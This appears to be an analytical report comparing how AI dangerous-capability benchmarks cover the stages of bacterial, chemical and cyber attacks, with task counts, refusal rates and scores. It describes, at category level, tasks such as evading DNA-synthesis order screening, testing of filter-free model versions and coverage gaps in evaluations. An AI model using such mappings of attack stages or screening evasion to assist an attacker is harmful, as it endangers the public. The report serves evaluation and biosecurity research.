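| Attack enhancement | 2% | 18 | 1% | 5.6% |
| Operational security | 7% | 29 | 2% | 3.4% |

The graded answers add up to 1,228, more than the 1,010 prompts in the benchmark, probably because some prompts count towards several categories. The researchers had planned to look for prompts that cut across the schema.

Production rose from a fifth of the queries to a quarter of the graded answers in the pilot, while operational security fell from 7% to just over 2%. Operational security had 29 graded answers for 13 tasks, so some of those tasks may have had none. These counts exclude the prompts the model refused, about 80 in total. If many of those concerned operational security, the benchmark covers it better than these figures suggest.

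The small categories have too few answers to support much of a conclusion. In operational security, one of 29 answers was above the cautious risk threshold, so the true rate could be as high as 15% at the usual 95% confidence level. In attack enhancement, one of 18 answers was above it, and the true rate could be as high as 24%. Both upper limits are above the 10% average for the whole benchmark, so the low percentages in these categories are not evidence that the model is safer there.

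Ackerman and colleagues judged that the results did not differ drastically between categories, and advised the model's developer to apply safeguards across all of them. That advice is sensible, but the differences are larger than it implies. In target selection, 12 of 62 answers were above the threshold, compared with 11 of 208 in acquisition, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. The category figures for another measure, the share of answers that are either dangerous or both accurate and complete, are best ignored. The overall figure is 47.6%, but every category's figure is above 75%, which is impossible if the researchers calculated both in the same way.

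The pilot is also a year old. Because 88% of the answers already met the cautious standard for accuracy, that measure can show little difference between newer models and the one tested. Ellison and colleagues found the same problem in many other biology tasks. Completeness leaves more room for improvement and may now be the more informative score.

### Three criticisms of earlier tests

Ackerman and colleagues designed the schema to answer three criticisms of earlier benchmarks. The first is that scattered questions miss the parts of a threat and the links between them. They imagine two models taking a test of 100 questions, such as a selection from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark. The first gets 40 right and the second gets 50, so the second looks more dangerous. But if the questions fall into ten groups of ten, each measuring a different aspect of risk, the first model might get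 four right in every group, while the second gets everything right in five groups and nothing in the other five. It is then unclear which model is more dangerous, and the total scores hide this difference.

The same argument applies to the stages of an attack. A model that gives complete answers about half the stages and none about the rest might leave an attacker stuck, while one that gives partial answers about every stage might help throughout. The schema partly addresses this problem because the researchers can trace each prompt to a task and report results by category.

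It does much less to capture the links. The researchers asked for queries that did not depend on a particular bacterium, and the graders scored each answer separately. An attacker would need a series of answers that work together, for one agent and one route. If 10% of the answers in each category are dangerous, those answers might fit together into a single plan or belong to dozens of unrelated ones. *ABC-Bench* later called for tasks that match the steps of a single pathway, which makes it easier to judge whether the answers fit together but covers fewer ways of carrying out an attack. A count of tasks by route would show outsiders which routes the schema covers from start to finish. The experts' labels should make such a count possible, though publishing it might draw attention to particular routes.

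The second criticism is that earlier tests ignored differences between attackers. An answer that helps a terrorist with little training may be useless to a scientist in a state weapons programme. Ackerman and colleagues responded by having non-experts write some of the queries, and planned to include them again when writing prompts. But neither the table nor the pilot results by category separate queries by author or type of attacker, so readers can't check whether the mixture is a good one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups of users and levels of expertise. The table could have done something similar by counting expert and non-expert queries separately in each category.

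Even that division would have been a rough guide to real attackers. The researchers acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody involved in the study had planned or carried out a biological attack, and that a motivated attacker might think of an approach the experts had missed. They therefore recommend combining benchmarks with other methods such as red teaming. They also say that the work does not cover viruses and other non-bacterial threats, automated laboratories, or specialised AI tools for designing proteins or viruses, and they leave fuller treatment of models that act as agents or handle images for later. Stating these gaps is useful because readers could not see them in a table that only divides bacterial attacks into categories.

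The table helps outsiders most with the third criticism, that earlier tests concentrated on biology although an attack also depends on steps that have little to do with it. Bioweapon determination, target selection and operational security are largely non-technical, and together they have 35 of the 117 tasks and 27% of the queries. Their share fell to about 21% of the graded answers in the pilot, mostly because operational security had shrunk. Readers can't calculate non-technical coverage precisely, because categories such as acquisition mix both kinds of task and the researchers did not publish the counts of technical and operational tasks. The researchers also excluded general terrorism twice, first when the experts listed the tasks and again when reviewers filtered the queries, so the schema covers the operational side of an attack mainly where it is specific to biology.

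## Biology suites that publish an inventory of what they test

Ackerman and colleagues mapped a whole bacterial attack before they wrote any prompts. Most biology suites start with a few capabilities that someone knows how to test, and outsiders have to work out where those fit in an attack. Two organisations make this easier by publishing an inventory. SecureBio, a Massachusetts group that tests models for AI companies before release, has listed relevant capabilities that one of its suites leaves out. LatchBio, a San Francisco company, has published counts of its evaluations by function, organism, virus group and data type.

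### Three tasks and six capabilities

SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* tests AI agents, meaning models that can run code and use other software to finish a task. Anthropic and OpenAI refer to its tasks in their model reports. *ABC-Bench* calls for tasks that follow a single route to harm, and an appendix gives an example with four steps: choosing a pathogen, obtaining a sample, ordering material for genetic work, and having a robot carry out that work. Written questions could test the first step and agent tasks could test the rest, so evaluators may need several suites to cover one route.

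ABC-Bench has three tasks. In Fragment Design, an agent divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join. In Screening Evasion, the pieces must also get past the checks that suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent writes code for a robot that joins the pieces. Screening Evasion includes much of the work of Fragment Design, so the suite covers less than three separate tasks would. Each task has up to ten samples, but they add little coverage because they vary only in small ways, such as using a different DNA sequence.

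SecureBio published the full prompts for Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot. It withheld the prompt for Screening Evasion but described the task's aim, the agent's tools and the scoring criteria. The different treatment makes sense because the literature already explains how to do the first two tasks but has no protocol for the third. SecureBio also worded the withheld prompt to hide its malicious purpose from the model, and an attacker could have copied that wording if it had been published. *ABC-Bench* acknowledges that publishing any evaluation of this kind carries some attention hazard, but judges that the benefits outweigh it.

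The most useful part for outsiders is a list of six capabilities that matter for biosecurity, with an example task for each. The suite's three tasks fall under two of the six.

| Capability | Task in ABC-Bench |
|---|---|
| Writing code to manipulate genetic sequences | Fragment Design, Screening Evasion |
| Operating laboratory automation | Liquid Handling Robot |
| Combining public sequence data | None |
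| Using bioinformatics software and biological AI models | None |
| Purchasing materials | None |
| Analysing data | None |

SecureBio's list includes things it did not test as well as its three tasks, so readers can identify four gaps and take them into account. For example, a model that failed all three tasks might still be good at purchasing materials. Readers can also suggest others that the list omits. If SecureBio had listed only its tasks, readers would not have known whether it tested three things out of four or three out of thirty.

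The six capabilities are broad and probably not equally important, so covering two of them does not mean the suite covers a third of the risk. Coverage of those two is also incomplete. *ABC-Bench* reports that its main limitation is that an agent can largely complete the tasks by writing code. For instance, Screening Evasion tests whether an agent can get past screening software, but not whether it can find weaknesses in the wider procedure around that software.

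All six capabilities are also things an agent could do from a computer. None involves growing or releasing a pathogen, although the Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI both treat release as a separate stage. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* says the suite covers a "narrow slice" of what someone would need to acquire and use a dangerous pathogen.

### Scores that refusals removed

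SecureBio ran eight models on each task ten times. For comparison, it paid biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python programming, to spend up to five hours on each task without AI. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores exclude refused samples, and brackets show the percentage refused where it was above 1%.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
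|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (52%) | No usable score (90%) | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (50%) | No score (100%) | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (58%) | No score (100%) | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (28%) | No score (100%) | 0.73 (10%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
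| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

*ABC-Bench* reports that every model did better than the median expert on all three tasks. For Screening Evasion, the evidence supports this only for the four models that answered. The other four refused at least 90% of the samples, so the suite includes the task but barely measures their ability to do it. Readers could not tell this from the inventory alone.

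Partial refusals also make scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score for Fragment Design, but it refused 58% of the samples. Counting those as failures would reduce its score to about 0.42, well below Gemini's 0.94. Neither the perfect score nor 0.42 is a good measure of its ability, because a refusal is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the sample.

Models can earn partial credit, which makes it harder to estimate success across the whole chain. A model that met three-quarters of the criteria on every attempt would average 0.75 without ever completing the task. The product of Gemini's three scores, 0.73, is therefore not its chance of completing all three steps. To estimate that chance, evaluators would need to publish how often each model met all the criteria on the same attempt.

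The expert scores are the only public guide to how hard the tasks are, and they probably make the tasks look harder than they are. SecureBio points out that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool rather than by writing a Python script. Some experts made programming mistakes even though their prompts included more guidance on method than the final versions for models. The sample was also small, at nine to 13 experts per task.

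SecureBio tried a version of the robot task in a real laboratory with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. A human assistant described the equipment to the model and passed on any error messages until its code ran. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments, a better result than in simulation. A simulated score may therefore understate what a model can do on this task with a person helping.

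Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot can measure little further progress, since at least one model has a perfect score on each. Screening Evasion can measure more, but models refuse it more than any other task.

### LatchBio's 111 evaluations

*BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, tests whether agents can use data from published experiments to work out what a virus, bacterium or toxin does. Eight experts built the 111 evaluations. LatchBio restricts access to the full set but has released some of the evaluations and the code for constructing them.

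Each evaluation's main label is the biological function it concerns. For each label, this table gives the number of evaluations and the average pass rate, excluding refusals, across 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

| Function | Evaluations | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Immune escape | 22 | 31% |
| Data quality and methodology | 22 | 37% |
| Drug resistance | 21 | 43% |
| Transmissibility | 13 | 65% |
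| Virulence or toxicity | 13 | 28% |
| Fitness | 10 | 46% |
| Other | 10 | 24% |

The evaluations look fairly evenly spread across functions, with at least ten for each, but they are less evenly spread across organisms. Viruses have 56 evaluations, bacteria 35, toxins nine and other subjects 11. Two-thirds of the viral evaluations concern either coronaviruses, with 20 that are almost all about the virus that causes COVID-19, or influenza A, with 17. Filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola, have two.

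Readers could not see this skew from the function labels alone. Based on the published totals, the 22 evaluations of immune escape could all be about coronaviruses and influenza. Readers would need a table that breaks down each function by virus group to know whether they are. This matters because a model could be good at interpreting data on coronaviruses, which scientists have studied intensively since 2020, and much worse with a less familiar family. If a model failed both filovirus evaluations, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 78%, by the formula used for the locked office.

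Wang and colleagues say that their coverage reflects the published data available. The gaps therefore depend on what scientists have chosen to study and publish, which may differ from what an attacker would choose. An attacker interested in a neglected virus would also have less public data to give an agent, which is some reassurance, but the shortage of evaluations is not evidence that the virus is less dangerous.

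Agents have to interpret laboratory measurements in 87 of the evaluations, molecular structures in 16, and genetic or protein sequences in eight. They passed 43% of the evaluations with laboratory measurements but only 24% of those with structures. Twelve of the 13 transmissibility evaluations use measurements, while nearly a third of those on virulence or toxicity use structures. Wang and colleagues think this explains part of the gap in scores between the two functions. A low score under "virulence" may partly mean that agents are bad at interpreting structures.

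The inventory has no difficulty levels and no human scores. The researchers chose tasks where they had seen agents fail, so a pass rate of 31% on immune escape does not mean that agents would fail most ordinary tasks on that subject. They also included only tasks with a single answer that software can check, so the suite leaves out more open-ended judgments, which would probably matter to both attackers and public health agencies.

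LatchBio withholds the exact breakdown of refusals by function, organism and virus group, but offers it to qualified partners. Publishing it might show attackers which subjects the safeguards miss. But refusals affected some functions more than others, since counting them as failures lowers the pass rate from 65% to 38% for transmissibility and only from 28% to 25% for virulence or toxicity.

Wang and colleagues present the benchmark mainly as a test of whether agents could help scientists respond to an outbreak. They do not describe an attacker or link the functions to stages of an attack, so anyone using the results to judge misuse risk would have to add those parts of the threat model.

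### The make-up of the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio lists the test's topics as virus isolation, genetic manipulation, tissue culture and troubleshooting experiments. Some questions include images, because laboratory workers often have to interpret what they see. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the VCT is meant to test knowledge that people learn from colleagues rather than textbooks.

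SecureBio also says that it left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. A low score would therefore not show that a model lacks knowledge of the most dangerous parts of virology. This gap no longer matters much for the strongest models, because their scores are high, but it would matter if a developer used the VCT to argue that a weaker model was safe.

Expert scores again measure difficulty. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *ais are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the original results from 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% then. In November 2026, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model scored about the same on VCT-v2, an updated version that makes shortcuts harder, although the answer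 format can also affect scores on this test.

An expert average shows that the questions are hard for specialists, but not how the difficulty varies. The 61% also has the weakness that Ackerman and colleagues found in total scores, but SecureBio could publish a separate score for each of the four topics without revealing any questions.

### A portfolio of private tests

The VCT and ABC-Bench belong to a larger collection. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai explained that SecureBio designs each test to measure one capability and then combines tests into a suite for a particular route of attack. If a different route becomes more worrying, SecureBio can recombine them.

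OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with the company's biological content filters switched off. SecureBio's public report describes seven tests.

| Test | Topic | Size | Comparison with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 322 questions | Yes |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | Not stated | Yes |
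| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern | Not stated | Yes |
| World Class Bio | Rare specialist knowledge | 96 questions | Yes |
| ABC-Bench | DNA design, screening and assembly | 3 tasks | Yes |
| ABLE | Protein design with biological AI models | 9 tasks | For three tasks |
| BioTIER | Refusal of hazardous requests | 542 prompts | No |

Comparing these descriptions shows where one suite covers what another leaves out. The VCT excludes general molecular biology, but the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers it. ABLE tests the use of biological AI models, one of the four capabilities that ABC-Bench lists but doesn't test. Purchasing materials and the stages after the laboratory work still have no obvious test.

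The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has the most direct link to misuse, because a panel of experts chose its pathogens with misuse in mind. SecureBio names the broad groups of pathogens, which include certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses, but does not state how many questions there are in total or for each group. Readers therefore can't check for a skew like the one in LatchBio's suite. Under STREAM, a developer who reported this test would have to state at least the total number of questions.

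GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the VCT, 56% on the molecular biology test, 65% on the human pathogen test and 53% on World Class Bio. SecureBio places it at the 100th percentile of experts on all four. Once a model reaches that percentile, comparing it with experts can't show how much harder the remaining questions are or whether a later model has improved. The 100th percentile is also easier to reach than it sounds, because experts often answered only some of the questions. On World Class Bio, the one expert the model did not beat had answered only two.

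ABLE has the most detailed public description. Its tasks follow a single workflow, with one task for planning and eight for carrying out the steps. SecureBio gives the aim, tools and scoring criteria for each task without naming the protein or its purpose, so readers can see that the suite goes from the initial plan to the choice of final designs. But evaluators supply prepared material for some steps, such as eight finished designs for the agent to rank, so a model could pass every task and still struggle to do the whole workflow alone.

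### The limits SecureBio declares

On most of the ABLE tasks, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining responses. Some of the refusals still contained useful answers. The model refused in every attempt at the planning task, but it often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. It at least partly refused 23% of the Screening Evasion samples, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. Excluding refusals can therefore discard evidence of what a model can do.

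SecureBio also had three experts talk to the models for about 22 hours in total. These conversations have no task list, so the report instead lists the experts' fields of research and the viruses they had worked on. That gives outsiders a rough idea of the subjects the experts could judge. Two of the three had trouble finding the limits of the model's knowledge in their own specialities because it refused too often. The experts did not systematically try to bypass its safeguards, and SecureBio was uncertain whether a determined user could do so.

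When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, it reduced the problem of refusals by also testing a "railfree" version with no content filters and no trained tendency to refuse. The normal version refused the screening task outright, but the railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had seen on it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that the model's approach would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice. Evaluators with access to such a version can fill the empty cells in a table like ABC-Bench's without publishing more about the task.

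This public summary gives less detail about the tests than the GPT-5.5 report. It describes four knowledge tests and three agent tests and gives scores for most of them, but it omits the number of questions and refers readers to a longer technical report for the methods. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, while the April report gave 53%. The later comparison probably used the released model or a different setup, but readers can't tell which from the summary.

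The list of tests had changed again by the December report on GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's public summary includes two agent tests, one on reproducing published biological AI tools and the other a harder version of Screening Evasion. The protein-design workflow and the robot task from the June testing are missing, and the summary doesn't explain why. SecureBio may have dropped the robot task because models had already scored perfectly on it. Dropping an easy test loses little information about the best models, but a reader who saw only the December list might wrongly conclude that nobody had tested whether AI can operate laboratory robots.

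## Chemical weapons tests and the joint chemical-biological label

SecureBio and LatchBio describe suites that test biology, but AI companies often report chemical and biological risks together. For example, Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover both kinds of weapon, and STREAM is a standard for "ChemBio" benchmarks. Most of the tests that companies list concern biology, but a reader who sees a low risk rating under a joint heading could reasonably assume that the company tested both subjects thoroughly.

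### The chemical share of joint suites

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* lists the benchmarks in three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The list has 12 entries, counting different versions of a test separately. Only the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) appears to have a chemical part, and only Google DeepMind used it. The study left out red teaming and experiments with human participants, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested chemistry in those ways.

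Amazon publishes enough to calculate the chemical share of its test questions. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) lists five automated benchmarks under one heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One is the chemical part of WMDP, which has 408 questions. The other four are biological: the biology part of WMDP (1,273 questions), BioLP-Bench (800), ProtocolQA (108) and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (322, if Amazon used all of it). Chemistry therefore makes up about 14% of the questions.

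The difference in format is probably more serious. Three of the four biology benchmarks test whether a model can find or fix problems in laboratory work, but the only chemical one is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It can't show whether a model could help someone whose reaction had failed. Amazon also runs studies with human participants, which could test this if they included chemistry.

A developer's description of a benchmark can also be less informative than the benchmark's own description. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) says that the WMDP questions concern cloning, pathogen handling, toxin synthesis and radiochemical separations. This list omits WMDP's questions about obtaining and deploying chemicals.

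More recent reports differ in whether they separate chemical from biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, still has a single threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, gives chemical weapons their own section, so readers can see the chemical evidence, but the testing is still thin. It rests on the chemical part of WMDP, the test that Google DeepMind used in spring 2025, whereas the biological rating draws on tests of knowledge, agents and refusals and on a study with human participants. The report warns that the chemical test measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to develop or deploy a weapon.

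Outside testers can separate the subjects too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 54 models separate scores for chemical and biological misuse, and keeps the test items private. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards for chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance for biological ones. These scores measure safeguards rather than capability, but a developer could split its capability scores in the same way.

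### WMDP's eight chemical categories

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark*, of which 412 are chemical. They started from a threat model with five steps: obtaining materials, making the weapon, purifying and checking it, transporting it secretly, and deploying it. They assumed the attacker would mostly have to work outside a regulated laboratory and could not buy from the large chemical suppliers. They then sorted the questions into eight categories.

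| Category | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 130 | 32% |
| Synthesis | 78 | 19% |
| Deployment mechanisms | 65 | 16% |
| Miscellaneous | 42 | 10% |
| Sourcing and procurement | 41 | 10% |
| Analysis and verification | 21 | 5% |
| Purification | 20 | 5% |
| Bypassing detection | 15 | 4% |
| All categories | 412 | 100% |

General knowledge and miscellaneous questions, which belong to no particular step, make up 42% of the total. The other 240 questions are spread unevenly across the steps. Secret transport is one of the five steps but has no category of its own. Li and colleagues put it under bypassing detection, which also includes obtaining materials covertly and avoiding liability, so transport has at most 15 questions and may have only a few. Outsiders can see this gap because Li and colleagues published both the threat model and the counts.

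The table also mixes chemical weapons with explosives. If half of the synthesis questions concern explosives, only 39 are about making a chemical weapon. Readers can check the split because the questions are public, but if the questions were secret, they would have only the label "synthesis".

Evaluators now use a slightly smaller version. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's library of tests, lists 3,668 questions. Amazon counts 408 chemical questions, four fewer than the original table, so that table is still a good guide to the chemical part.

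### Testing near the hazardous knowledge

Publishing a test of the most hazardous knowledge would have spread that knowledge, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. In chemistry they relied on neighbours, collecting questions near the boundary of what they could safely publish on topics such as synthesis, where questions range from harmless to very hazardous. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, two more experts checked each remaining question in biology and chemistry, and lawyers helped check the benchmark against US export controls.

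This method shows which topics a test covers, but not whether a model knows the most hazardous parts of them, because the most sensitive questions are deliberately left out of every category. The published counts, like those for the bacterial schema, describe only what was left after the review.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The argument about low scores depends on models that lack the neighbouring knowledge also lacking the hazardous knowledge. That is plausible for a model trained on ordinary text, but it could be false if a developer had specifically removed the neighbouring knowledge.

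Li and colleagues tested unlearning, a technique for removing knowledge from models, and their results are directly relevant to the joint label. They tried to remove knowledge of biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. This table shows two models' biology and chemistry scores before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25%.

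| Model | Biology before | Biology after | Chemistry before | Chemistry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 29.3% | 44.2% | 40.5% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 30.9% | 54.4% | 50.2% |

Both models lost most of the biology knowledge that WMDP measures but kept nearly all of the chemistry knowledge. A low biology score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks chemical knowledge, even if a developer reports biology and chemistry under one heading.

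### How models score

OpenAI's GPT-4 got 59.7% of the chemical questions right in 2024. By July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had tested 18 models, and all of them beat the expert average of 43.3%. Their scores ranged from 53.2% to 79.4%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest. That average comes from only two experts working without reference material, so it is a low and rather uncertain bar.

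Newer models probably score higher, and some may have memorised answers because the questions have been online since 2024. Beam's developer fixed the version of the test it used, which makes scores comparable between models but doesn't prevent memorisation. WMDP results are no longer reassuring once a model scores high.

A single chemical score is also a poor measure of performance in the smaller categories. A model that guessed on all 15 questions about bypassing detection would have about a 6% chance of getting at least seven right, a higher share than the experts averaged on the whole test. Publishing a separate score for that category would help only if the category had more questions.

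Shanghai AI Lab combines three tests of dangerous chemical knowledge and two tests of refusals into one safety score, with a warning line at 51.3%. This makes its results harder to interpret. A model that matched the best published result on all three knowledge tests would still score 62%, on the safe side of the line, if it refused every request in the other two.

A newer test, DualChem, leaves more room for improvement. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes its 600 questions, which could come from either a legitimate chemist or an attacker. Scale AI developed the test under an agreement with CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards, and government experts informed its scope and taxonomy. The test is meant to help government agencies judge the risks AI models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

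More than 30 models averaged about 50% on DualChem, and the best reached about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with AI help. This comparison is better evidence of uplift than a model's score alone, although answering questions is much easier than working in a laboratory. Models also often recognised that a question could be dangerous but answered it anyway.

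### Chemical stages in other frameworks

Shanghai AI Lab divides biological attacks into the same six stages as the Frontier Model Forum, but has no equivalent list for chemical attacks. It says its chemical tests mainly concern ideation and design. The five tests contain 3,007 questions and prompts: 408 from WMDP, 1,545 about toxicity and safety, and 1,054 that test refusals.

One label for all five tests hides some of what they cover. WMDP has questions on sourcing and deployment, which go well beyond design. The large total, however, overstates what the tests cover, because nearly four-fifths of the knowledge questions concern toxicity or safety. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a forum post by a researcher with a PhD in chemistry, points out that toxicology data is often already in structured databases. An attacker would probably need more help with the practical work.

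*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that monitor conversations, provides another list of stages, which it uses to sort rules for flagging discussions of tightly controlled chemicals. Evaluators could use similar headings to count test questions. This table compares these stages with WMDP's categories and the areas named in the DualChem announcement.

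| Step | WMDP questions | Monitoring rules | DualChem areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a molecule | No separate category | No separate heading | Molecular design |
| Obtaining materials | 41 | Acquisition | Not named |
| Making the weapon | 78 | Production | Synthesis procedures |
| Purifying and checking | 41 | Production | Purification, validation |
| Preparing it for use | No separate category | Formulation | Not named |
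| Avoiding detection | 15 | Circumventing controls | Not named |
| Deployment | 65 | Weaponization and delivery | Not named |

DualChem's named areas mostly concern laboratory work, though they also include information management. Sehwag gives them as examples, so there may be others, but the announcement contains no evidence that the test covers obtaining materials or deploying a weapon.

None of the three lists has a separate entry for scaling up production. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* argues that scale is especially important in chemistry because chemicals generally do not multiply after release as pathogens can, so the harm is limited by how much someone can make and release. It therefore raises the concern that biologists who design joint tests will overlook scale-up, troubleshooting and deployment. The importance of scale depends on the threat model, though. One commenter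 on the post was mainly concerned about targeted assassinations, for which large quantities would matter much less.

Another commenter gave the usual reason for concentrating on biology, which is that a pandemic could kill far more people than a chemical attack. Shanghai AI Lab also prioritizes biological threats, partly because they could disrupt society. The greater potential harm is a good reason to spend more on biology tests, but it doesn't make their results informative about chemistry.

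Outsiders can find other omissions by comparing public benchmarks. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter article, compared them and found that all test whether a model knows, reasons about or refuses dangerous chemistry, but none tests whether it could help an analyst detect a secret weapons programme. Detection is a defensive skill, so a test of dangerous capabilities can omit it without leaving a coverage gap, but the same kind of comparison could reveal actual gaps.

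### What an adequate count would contain

For chemical test suites with secret tasks, no developer or institute appears to have published how many tasks cover each stage of an attack. WMDP has the most detailed public breakdown, but its questions are also public.

An evaluator with a secret suite could start from WMDP's categories. They have been public since 2024, so reusing them would give an attacker almost nothing new. Transport and scaling up would each need a row, and chemical weapons would need to be counted separately from explosives. General-knowledge items should also be counted separately, since they can make a suite look much larger without testing any particular step.

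The evaluator would then divide each row by format and by difficulty, measured against a stated group such as chemistry graduates. Readers need to know the format because forty multiple-choice questions on synthesis are weaker evidence than forty troubleshooting tasks. It would also help to publish how many tasks reviewers removed from each row as too sensitive and how many the model refused.

Such a suite could be built with 609 tasks, about as many as DualChem has questions. It would cover seven steps (WMDP's five, plus scaling up and preparing the weapon for use) at three levels of difficulty, which makes 21 cells of 29 tasks each. If a model fails all 29 tasks in a cell, its success rate on similar tasks is probably below 10%, by the formula used for the locked office. The tasks would have to use written answers, because a model can guess at multiple-choice questions. WMDP cost more than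 $200,000 to develop, or about $48 per question, but written answers would cost more to grade, and practical tasks would cost even more.

The table's rows should describe capabilities, not particular chemicals. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* doubts that questions about a list of 500 dangerous chemicals would show whether a model could plan a synthesis or fix a failed reaction. A table organised by chemical would also be an attention hazard.

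## Google DeepMind's fifty cyber challenges, described by attack stage and difficulty

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 secret capture-the-flag challenges from Google DeepMind by attack stage, skill and difficulty. This comes fairly close to a published count by attack stage, which no developer appears to have released for a secret chemical suite. However, the paper gives these descriptions separately, and some important gaps would show up only in a table that combined them.

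### From 12,000 attempts to 50 challenges

The framework has four steps. The first is to collect typical attacks, which Rodriguez and colleagues compare to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They want to know whether AI is making the attacks in the basket cheaper to carry out. To fill it, they used Google's records of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, as well as a large dataset of other incidents. They gave priority to attacks that were likely and would do a lot of damage, and settled on seven:

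- phishing, which uses deceptive messages
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service so that people can't use it
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which exploit weaknesses that defenders don't yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

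The second step is to find each attack's bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest or most expensive for attackers. AI would change the economics most by making those stages cheaper. Ten offensive security experts at Google studied 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total.

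These estimates are rough because only one or two experts estimated the costs of each attack, and a single case could change the averages a lot. For example, including SolarWinds raised the average cost of an attack's final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

In the third step, the researchers chose challenges that test the skills an attacker needs at the bottlenecks. In the last step, they used the results to judge where AI might reduce attackers' costs and where defenders should focus.

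The 50 challenges came from an unpublished library belonging to Pattern Labs, a company that develops such tests. Rodriguez and colleagues say that this avoids contamination, because none of the challenges is based on a public one. They also describe the benchmark as something they developed with outside organisations. If they mostly picked from the existing library rather than writing new challenges, the suite would not test any bottleneck for which Pattern Labs had never written a challenge, however much it hindered attackers.

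### Thirty-two techniques in seven stages

Rodriguez and colleagues divide an attack into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. For more detail within each stage, they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that is based on real incidents and organised by the attacker's goals.

The researchers published a list of representative techniques that the challenges cover at each stage. For each stage, this table gives the number of techniques listed, an example, and the stage's average share of the cost of the 13 historical attacks.

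| Stage | What the attacker does | Share of cost | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% | 5 | Active scanning |
| Weaponization | Prepares the means of attack | 36% | 4 | Exploiting a public-facing application |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 | Cross-site scripting |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to break in | 10% | 8 | SQL injection |
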